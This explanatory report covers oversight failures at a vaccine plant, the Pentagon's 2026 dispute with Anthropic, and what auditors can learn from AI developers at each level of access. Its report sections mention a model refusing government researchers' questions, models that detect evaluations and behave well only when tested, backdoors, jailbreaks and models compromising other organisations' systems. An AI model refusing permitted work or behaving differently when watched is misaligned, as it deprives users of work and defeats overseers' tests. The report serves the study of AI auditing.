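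Emergent's chairman and its chief executive apologised at a congressional hearing in May 2021 and acknowledged some of the failures, though the committee's staff thought they still played down the contamination. The company claimed to have dealt with the quality concerns before production resumed. In reports to the health department in the summer of 2020, it had disclosed that most of its temporary workers had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

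### How well the model fits Bayview

The model explains the government's early choices fairly well. A vaccine plant was worth a great deal in 2020, so S was high and officials tolerated lapses that might have closed a plant in an ordinary year. One plant wasted more than half of its output and still supplied about 180 million doses. Officials could also count on tests of each batch to keep bad vaccine from patients, so an accident at a plant would do less harm.

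When the government finally stopped production in April 2021, Americans were already receiving Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, which were not made at Bayview, so S had fallen. The government had also just learned of the cross-contamination, which raised p. Either change could explain the halt.

The FDA had also misjudged the risk. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine centre, told the committee's staff "shame on us" for thinking that Emergent's manufacturing experience would enable it to make these vaccines to a high standard. An overseer that had knowingly accepted the risk because it needed the product would not have to say this. The restart is also hard to explain by S alone, since Americans had other vaccines by then, though poorer countries were still short of them. The FDA planned a full inspection for October 2021 but postponed it, partly because of production delays, and had not returned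 by May 2022. Meanwhile, Canadian, South African and European regulators found that the plant did not comply with their standards.

The need for the product seems to explain the FDA's leniency in February 2021 and the restart that summer better than the politics of either administration does. Both came after President Biden took office, although the Democratic committee staff who wrote the 2022 report directed most of their criticism of the government at the Trump administration.

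It is unclear whether an earlier halt would have saved more doses. Emergent failed to fix the plant during the 2021 pause, which lasted more than three months. A similar pause in the summer of 2020 might have delayed the vaccines without improving them, but it would have given officials a reason to look for another plant before they had committed so much production to this one.

The government did little to punish Emergent. It had paid the company $330 million by the time the contract ended in November 2021, and it did not ask for any of the money back because the FDA had released some of the vaccine. It could have terminated the contract for default, but ended it by agreement to avoid a long and costly legal battle. Johnson & Johnson moved to end its own agreement in May 2022, after the committee revealed that Emergent had removed the tags. A senior Johnson & Johnson representative described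 this as a shift "from capability to misconduct". A customer can send engineers to help an incompetent supplier, but it cannot judge the risk if the supplier hides problems at its plant.

### How a repeated lapse comes to look normal

People can also let a lapse continue because they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the rings on some earlier flights, although the design was supposed to prevent any erosion. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, analysed the damage and concluded that the seals had enough margin to fly again. When they found more erosion, they judged it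 against the damage they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. She argued that managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Most of the decisions followed NASA's procedures, and each seemed reasonable given the one before. The engineers' idea of acceptable damage had changed so gradually that nobody had to decide to abandon the original standard.

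A run of good luck makes this easier. Suppose a lapse adds a 4 percent chance of disaster to every flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. If a lapse created a hypothetical 4% chance of disaster on each flight, a record that good would occur more than a third of the time, so it would be weak evidence that the lapse was harmless. Engineers who see only the successful flights may still lower their estimate of the risk after each one.

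A regulator that deliberately tolerates a lapse still regards it as a lapse. It lets the work continue because it has no ready replacement for the supplier, and it would act if it found one. Where people have come to see the lapse as normal, the availability of another supplier makes no difference, because nobody sees a reason to switch. An outsider who has not grown used to the fault can help, as can a limit set before anyone has an excuse to move it. For example, an agency could give every exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify it again from the original standard.

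The FDA's conduct at Bayview looks more like deliberate toleration. Its inspectors recorded the breaches at each visit, and Marks was fairly certain that Emergent knew it was receiving leniency. Emergent itself, however, showed signs of normalization, although some of its managers could still see that the standard was low. After the FDA criticised the plant in June 2020, Emergent's head of quality wrote that the agency's expectations were "at a new level for us". Karen Smith, the chief medical officer, objected that the plant should always have been able to pass an FDA audit. Another executive said he had been warning senior colleagues about the quality systems for a few years.

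Some cases are hard to classify, such as the camera at Y-12 that stayed broken for six months. Officials there knew about it but thought they had no right to insist on a repair.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to drop an AI developer it had come to rely on. The episode shows how long a determined customer with a large budget needed to replace a frontier model. It isn't evidence of how much danger the department would tolerate, because the dispute was over terms of use, not a safety lapse.

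Government agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies doing classified work. In July 2025 it signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million, as did three other companies. The Pentagon later insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights.

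According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred such uses and that people had to trust the military to some extent. So the two sides may have disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could write limits into its contract.

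On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its technology. The government had normally applied this label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

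In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that this law required only a reasonable finding of risk, not proof of malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

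The appeals court relied partly on two earlier episodes. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a real operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority still thought it significant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. This concern about dependence would apply to any developer that keeps control of its model.

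On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in its support, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found the reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

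### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks past his deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report, does not establish why the Pentagon missed the deadline. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after the order, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran as late as the week before the announcement.

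Claude was hard to remove partly because it was inside another company's product. Palantir, a defence contractor, runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Claude within Maven to sort through large amounts of data and identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play". However, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC's sources contradict him about Maven, and neither account includes evidence that would settle the matter.

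Some smaller customers reacted faster, presumably because they had fewer systems to rebuild. Within about a week of the ban, ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had begun cutting back their use of Claude for defence work and looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

The Pentagon also lacked an alternative at first. In the week of the ban, xAI became only the second company approved for use in classified settings. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI models or services for those systems. The Pentagon also needed a replacement on terms it would accept. OpenAI's chief executive said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, although OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow any lawful use. More suppliers would not have helped the Pentagon if every developer had insisted on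 the same exceptions as Anthropic.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the Pentagon would have been stuck if that model had fallen behind its rivals. The same reasoning applies to safety. If someone had found a dangerous fault in Claude in February, the Pentagon would have had to choose between using a faulty model in a war and fighting without a tool its analysts relied on. A phase-out spreads the disruption of losing a service over several months, but the danger remains during that time.

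Keeping a substitute ready can therefore be worthwhile. In the illustrative model, a substitute reduces S from 50 to 5. If the overseer expects to need a halt once every ten years, this saves an average of 45 / 10 = 4.5 a year, so the overseer could spend up to that much each year to keep the second supplier available. The saving disappears if both suppliers have the same fault, as could happen with AI models that passed the same flawed test.

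An agency may also have substitutes for some products but not others. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including its powerful Mythos models. On 20 November Michael repeated that the company was a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that when asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. That denial was narrower than the October statement that all use had stopped.

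An overseer that can replace a supplier has more power, but it won't necessarily use that power to make anyone safer. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it insisted on safeguards, and its supporters fear that other developers will now offer fewer of them. The Pentagon responds that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Both concerns are reasonable whether or not Claude was safe.

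The Pentagon also had an easier task than a regulator would. It needed to replace Claude only in its own systems and those of its contractors. Everyone else could go on using it, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use after the dispute. A regulator that halted a model because it was unsafe would take it away from every user at once. S would then include the losses of the hospitals, banks and software companies that had built the model into their work, and would rise with each new customer.

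## What each level of access to an AI developer lets an auditor establish

A regulator that wants to halt a widely used model has to show that the danger justifies the disruption, and the evidence it can gather depends on what the developer lets outsiders see. A transport agency can buy a brake and take it apart, but an AI developer can keep its model on its own servers and only let outsiders type questions.

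*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box access limits what any audit can find. The paper takes its terms from software testing. Black-box access gives the auditor only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the model. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the documents, code, data and internal test results behind the model. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had little more than black-box access.

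In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It was also only partly relevant, because a neural network's behaviour comes less from its source code than from its weights, the numbers set during training.

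### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access writes prompts and reads the replies. The most basic form is what any paying customer gets, but developers can offer more that is still black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several options. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. It can also reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

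These extras help because a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may either lack the knowledge or be withholding it. Testing a helpful-only version usually shows which, and the auditor can then test the public version separately to see how well the safeguards hold.

Black-box tests can prove that a danger exists, since a single working cyberattack shows that the model can produce one. They provide much weaker evidence that a danger is absent, because no auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Casper and colleagues report that these tests are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch it to different behaviour). An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

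A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor would see a good score but could not tell why it was good.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an auditor runs a test 300 times and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the auditor cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

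(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The auditor can therefore put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million runs without a failure.

Irregular reports that the incidents in its tests occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. An auditor who does 300 runs has about a 97 percent chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000.

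The bound also depends on the test resembling real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can also change so much in the weeks before release that the auditors' copy no longer matches the one customers receive. The bound from the 300 runs would then apply only to the auditors' copy.

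A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive people and spot evaluations could appear benign in tests and act otherwise once deployed. If a model always behaves well when it detects a test, no number of clean test runs can limit how often it might fail in use. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, describes models that increasingly cheat and detect when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how such a model would behave outside tests.

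Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. It would benefit from such access itself, but its reasoning still holds, because an auditor who sees only a model's replies has little chance of telling whether the model behaves well generally or only when observed.

### Grey-box access

With grey-box access, the auditor can read some of the numbers a language model uses to produce its replies. The model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, then picks one. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 999 times in 1,000. An auditor who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that doesn't start with a refusal, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 0.1 percent chance of such an answer on the first attempt. The advantage is smaller for failures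 that develop over a long answer, because the auditor has to follow many possible continuations.

Some developers could also let auditors fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses. This tests whether a model that declines to help with a weapon is unable to help or has only learned to refuse. If a little extra training brings out the ability, the model probably already had it, although the auditor must check that the new examples didn't teach it. Fine-tuning also shows what customers could do to a model if the developer lets them adjust it.

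Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues earlier classed fine-tuning as white-box access. Two audits with the same label may therefore involve different tests. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose the access and methods they used, which avoids the problem because a list of the permitted tests is more informative than the label.

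Grey-box access can also let an auditor see how each filter around the model responded, and so tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it. The auditor may then find that a developer's claim that its model is safe depends on a filter that an intruder or an employee could switch off.

### White-box access

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and its activations, the values it computes while processing a prompt. The auditor can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, to search for harmful prompts by moving step by step towards inputs that weaken the model's refusal, instead of guessing. Activations may reveal how the model represents a concept such as honesty, even when its replies look unremarkable. This makes white-box access the most promising way to examine a model that can detect when it is being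 tested, though nobody has shown that it works reliably.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which auditors searched for an objective hidden in a model. The team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

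Even full access to a model doesn't answer every question about the company. The weights don't show whether customers use the version the auditor examined, whether managers ignored a bad test result, or who has permission to turn off the filters.

### When more access helps

Goyal and colleagues compared access with two other resources auditors need, data (measured by the number of queries) and computing power (measured by the size of the program that analyses the answers). They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks and varied the resources together.

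One task was to estimate how differently a simple decision-making model treated two groups of people. Extra queries and computing power improved this estimate more than extra access did. Another task was to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer to a query with its answer to a different query, and access to the model's inner layers was decisive. The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Most of the benefit of access came from the first inner layer the auditor could see. For kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power still did.

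Given these results, a developer that will not expose its model's internals could offer a discrimination auditor more queries and computing power instead. That would be a poor trade for an auditor who suspects the developer of substituting answers, and this is when an overseer has most reason to insist on access to the internals. But the first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built themselves, so the amount of extra querying and computing needed to make up for missing internal access may be different for frontier models. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not. A developer willing to substitute a model's answers might also try to falsify the internal readings.

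Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that leading AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Suppose an auditor with white-box access reports that a lie detector found no deception. The auditor measured the detector's response to a set of conversations. If the detector was trained on only three kinds of lie, the result supports a claim about only those three kinds. A regulator could not take it as proof of honesty, even though the auditor had white-box access.

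### Documents and the developer's own test results

An auditor needs records to test claims about what a developer did. If a developer says it removed dangerous virology papers from the training data, an auditor who can search the data may find the papers, whereas querying the model gives indirect evidence at best.

Charnock and colleagues divide disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. For a developer's internal evaluations, minimal disclosure may be a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, the sample sizes and the uncertainty in the results. Comprehensive disclosure gives auditors the full internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the model.

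An assurance puts the company on record but gives an auditor nothing to check. Sample sizes would at least show that a clean result came from, say, 300 runs, and transcripts could show whether the testers had tried hard enough to make the model fail. Charnock and colleagues also point to developers that report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak. Readers may not notice, because each published figure can be accurate.

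How the auditor chooses the documents affects the result as much as how many there are. Suppose a developer has 20 internal reports, two of them damaging, and the auditor has time to read 10. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance that both damaging reports are among the 10 left unread is

(10 / 20) × (9 / 19) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent. If the developer picks the 10, it can leave out both every time. The auditor reads the same number of pages in either case and may come away equally satisfied. With random selection, the auditor would have to read 16 of the 20 reports to bring the risk of missing both below 5 percent.

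Random selection also requires a complete list. If the developer leaves the two damaging reports off it, the auditor will pick 10 of the remaining 18 and find neither. Staff may also learn to avoid writing such reports, much as employees at the Los Alamos nuclear site were reluctant to enter problems in their contractor's system. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the list with evidence that is harder to omit, such as server use. Large tests use a lot of computing power, so a week of heavy use with no matching report would be a good reason to ask questions.

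### Logs, staff and the limits of a visit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a developer allocates its computing power and makes decisions, and to interview its staff. Each source lets auditors check a different kind of claim. Logs can show whether a monitoring system was running when an agent escaped, and minutes may record that a safety team objected to a release. An employee can explain why no minutes exist, or mention a test that colleagues stopped discussing.

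Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which could use little of this access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They could still learn a lot about those seven questions, but any new question raised by an unexpected answer would have fallen outside the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

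Other incidents that summer received less outside scrutiny. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors today still rely to some extent on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most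 advanced developers.

Audits also go out of date. A developer may change the model, the software around it or the filters, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes. An assessor embedded in the company could notice such a change sooner than a team that visits once.

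### Models that only the developer uses

An auditor can only ask to examine a model that it knows exists, so internal deployment is the largest blind spot. Whatever a company chooses to disclose, outsiders can learn about a product on sale from customer complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' analysis, but they have none of these sources for a model that only employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine which models a company runs internally, what those models can do or how staff use them.

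These models can also be riskier than the ones on sale. Developers often use helpful-only versions for research, and may let a model read and change the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee could use such a system to cause harm, either deliberately or through a careless instruction. Several systems working together may behave in ways that none of them would alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they expand from a single model to groups of agents.

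A developer has some reasons to use weaker safeguards internally. It knows who its users are, it controls the computers, and its researchers may need a model that doesn't refuse. But the Hugging Face attack began during internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. Some evaluators now want outside tests to take place during training instead of just before release.

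Kwon and Casper compared how four regulatory frameworks treated internal deployment as of January 2026. Three were law, and the fourth, the US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was a bill in Congress.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company update its assessment? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Apparently, if a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt | When capabilities change "materially", which the company judges | Detailed reports on models placed on the market; for internal ones, mainly a general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents |
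| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the law does not define "extensive" use, and there is no register of developers | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review; no rule on changes in between | Confidential risk summaries without the test data; incident reports within 15 days; protected whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term; developers must register, and the law applies only to New York | As in California | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; no whistleblower protection |
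| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Enforcement applies only once a company releases the system | Yearly updates to Congress; the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and weights on request, if the regulator knows whom to ask |

The frameworks share product regulation's assumption that danger begins when a company puts something on the market. A released model has a version number and a launch date, which gives a regulator an obvious moment to ask for a new assessment. Engineers may adjust an internal model every day, so it has no such moment. A quarterly summary could describe a model that staff change substantially a week later.

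A regulator needs grounds to investigate an internal model, but it may never find any without an investigation. Whistleblowers and incident reports can supply some grounds, though only for incidents that a law covers. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California requires reports only of narrowly defined incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

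Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where regulators have inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. For AI, an auditor could start with a list of every model that employees use and what each is allowed to do. The developer would write that list too, so the auditor would again have to compare it with logs and computing records, which the auditor may or may not have the legal power to demand.

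### Short tests, shared interfaces and goodwill

Auditors often have too little time to make full use of their access. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

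Testers told Axios that they sometimes had only days for testing, where they once had weeks. They often share a single interface with other testers, and the developer limits how many queries it accepts. If such an interface allowed 1,000 test runs a day, the three million clean runs needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million would take more than eight years. The tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

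Some kinds of access can make up for a lack of time. Seeing the model's output probabilities gives an auditor more information per query, and a good account of the developer's own tests saves the auditor from repeating them. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to an auditor with four days left. Longer tests can also delay a developer's release and take up the time of employees who oversee them.

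Many of these limits exist because the tests are voluntary. Because companies choose to give access to their private models, Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes the short tests and restricted interfaces to this pressure, but gave no example of an evaluator softening a finding. A developer can also decline to submit a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, though it promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed incidents at OpenAI.

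*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access they needed never achieved more than partial independence. In the joint exercises, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks, but the published reports do not show that it ran the models. The study cites the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, because it ran tests that others had designed.

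These cases concern dependence on any supplier of infrastructure, and only some involve a frontier developer, but the conclusion still applies. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need to control their priorities, methods and publication, and to be able to continue their work from one model to the next. An auditor who fears losing access to next year's model has a reason to be lenient with this year's, even if the developer makes no threats. Payment by the developer can add to that pressure.

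### Why developers restrict access

Developers have serious reasons for keeping outsiders away from their models. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are stolen, and the thief can remove the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks from outside evaluation, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They include theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that persists after it should have ended. The paper, which Google supported, acknowledges a gap between the risks that people have publicly identified and those that are only possible.

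Smaller disclosures can reveal secrets too. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider may be able to infer a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably contain the risk with methods from other industries.

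Developers can allow much of that without handing over any files. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. The developer can host the analysis on its own servers or invite auditors to a secure room. It can also issue accounts that expire, limit each auditor to the material needed for the task and record every file they open. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies do. A badly drafted agreement could stop auditors from publishing their findings, so the terms need to cover only the developer's confidential information.

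Privacy is a further objection, because training data and logs may contain personal information. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists this risk alongside the threat to trade secrets. It also lists the risk that a company might accuse researchers of breaking copyright or its terms of service. Auditors may not need to read personal records if they can query the data and receive only a total.

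Auditors also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions, which lose their value once a developer can train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that an evaluation has to protect both sides. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with calls for open standards. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls for interpretable safety benchmarks and for public, standardised testing tools, built where developers are doing the work. An auditor could publish its method and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

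To address the problem of mutual secrecy, Google DeepMind has announced a pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). In general, a secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a test can run on a model while neither party sees what the other has put in. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers the enclave from the perspective of AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. On AVERI's site, Carly Tryens calls the enclave a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and observes that existing rules require secure and private audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

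Charnock and colleagues expect that tools such as enclaves must become more efficient at large computations, and easier to operate, before developers can rely on them at scale. An enclave also does not show by itself that the model inside is the one customers or employees use. An auditor would need separate evidence, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights that matches that of the deployed version.

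Governments may have their own reasons for secrecy. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one, and an agency could classify the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government has redacted a finding because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. Governments can also keep rules secret. According to Semafor, organisations from the left and the right have asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework that it declined to make public. An agency could reduce doubts about its redactions without revealing anything hazardous by publishing which version of the model it tested, what access it had and how many runs it did.

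## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access to all of a developer's files helps an auditor find faults, but the auditor may have less reason to report them if the developer picked it from several candidates and can pick another next year.

The choice can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model falls short of a safety standard, and each of five auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If a regulator picks one of them at random, the chance of a wrongful pass is 20 percent. If the developer can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one of them would pass the model is

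1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67 percent. Nobody has lied, but the result is more than three times as likely to be wrong.

Payment also gives the auditor a motive to be lenient. Suppose an auditor expects a client to bring in $200,000 in profit a year for five more years, so a failing report puts $1 million at risk. If the auditor passes the client anyway, the error has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $10 million. The expected cost of leniency is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000, less than the $1 million at risk, so the lenient report pays better. A rule against paying more for a pass would not change this, because the auditor would still want next year's contract.

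An overseer could itself choose the auditor, so that the auditor would not lose future business by issuing a failing report. It could also check more of the auditor's work. If the chance of discovering leniency rose to 20 percent, the expected cost of leniency to the auditor would be $2 million, which is more than the auditor would gain from it.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested both remedies together in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

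The scheme had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the audits were unreliable, and the board gave most reports only a cursory review.

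Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported, because they charged less than a proper audit would cost. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old rules during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the economists estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the sample.

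The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
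3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the colleges did not announce their visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

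Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check them. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit but the college found one above it. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the limit.

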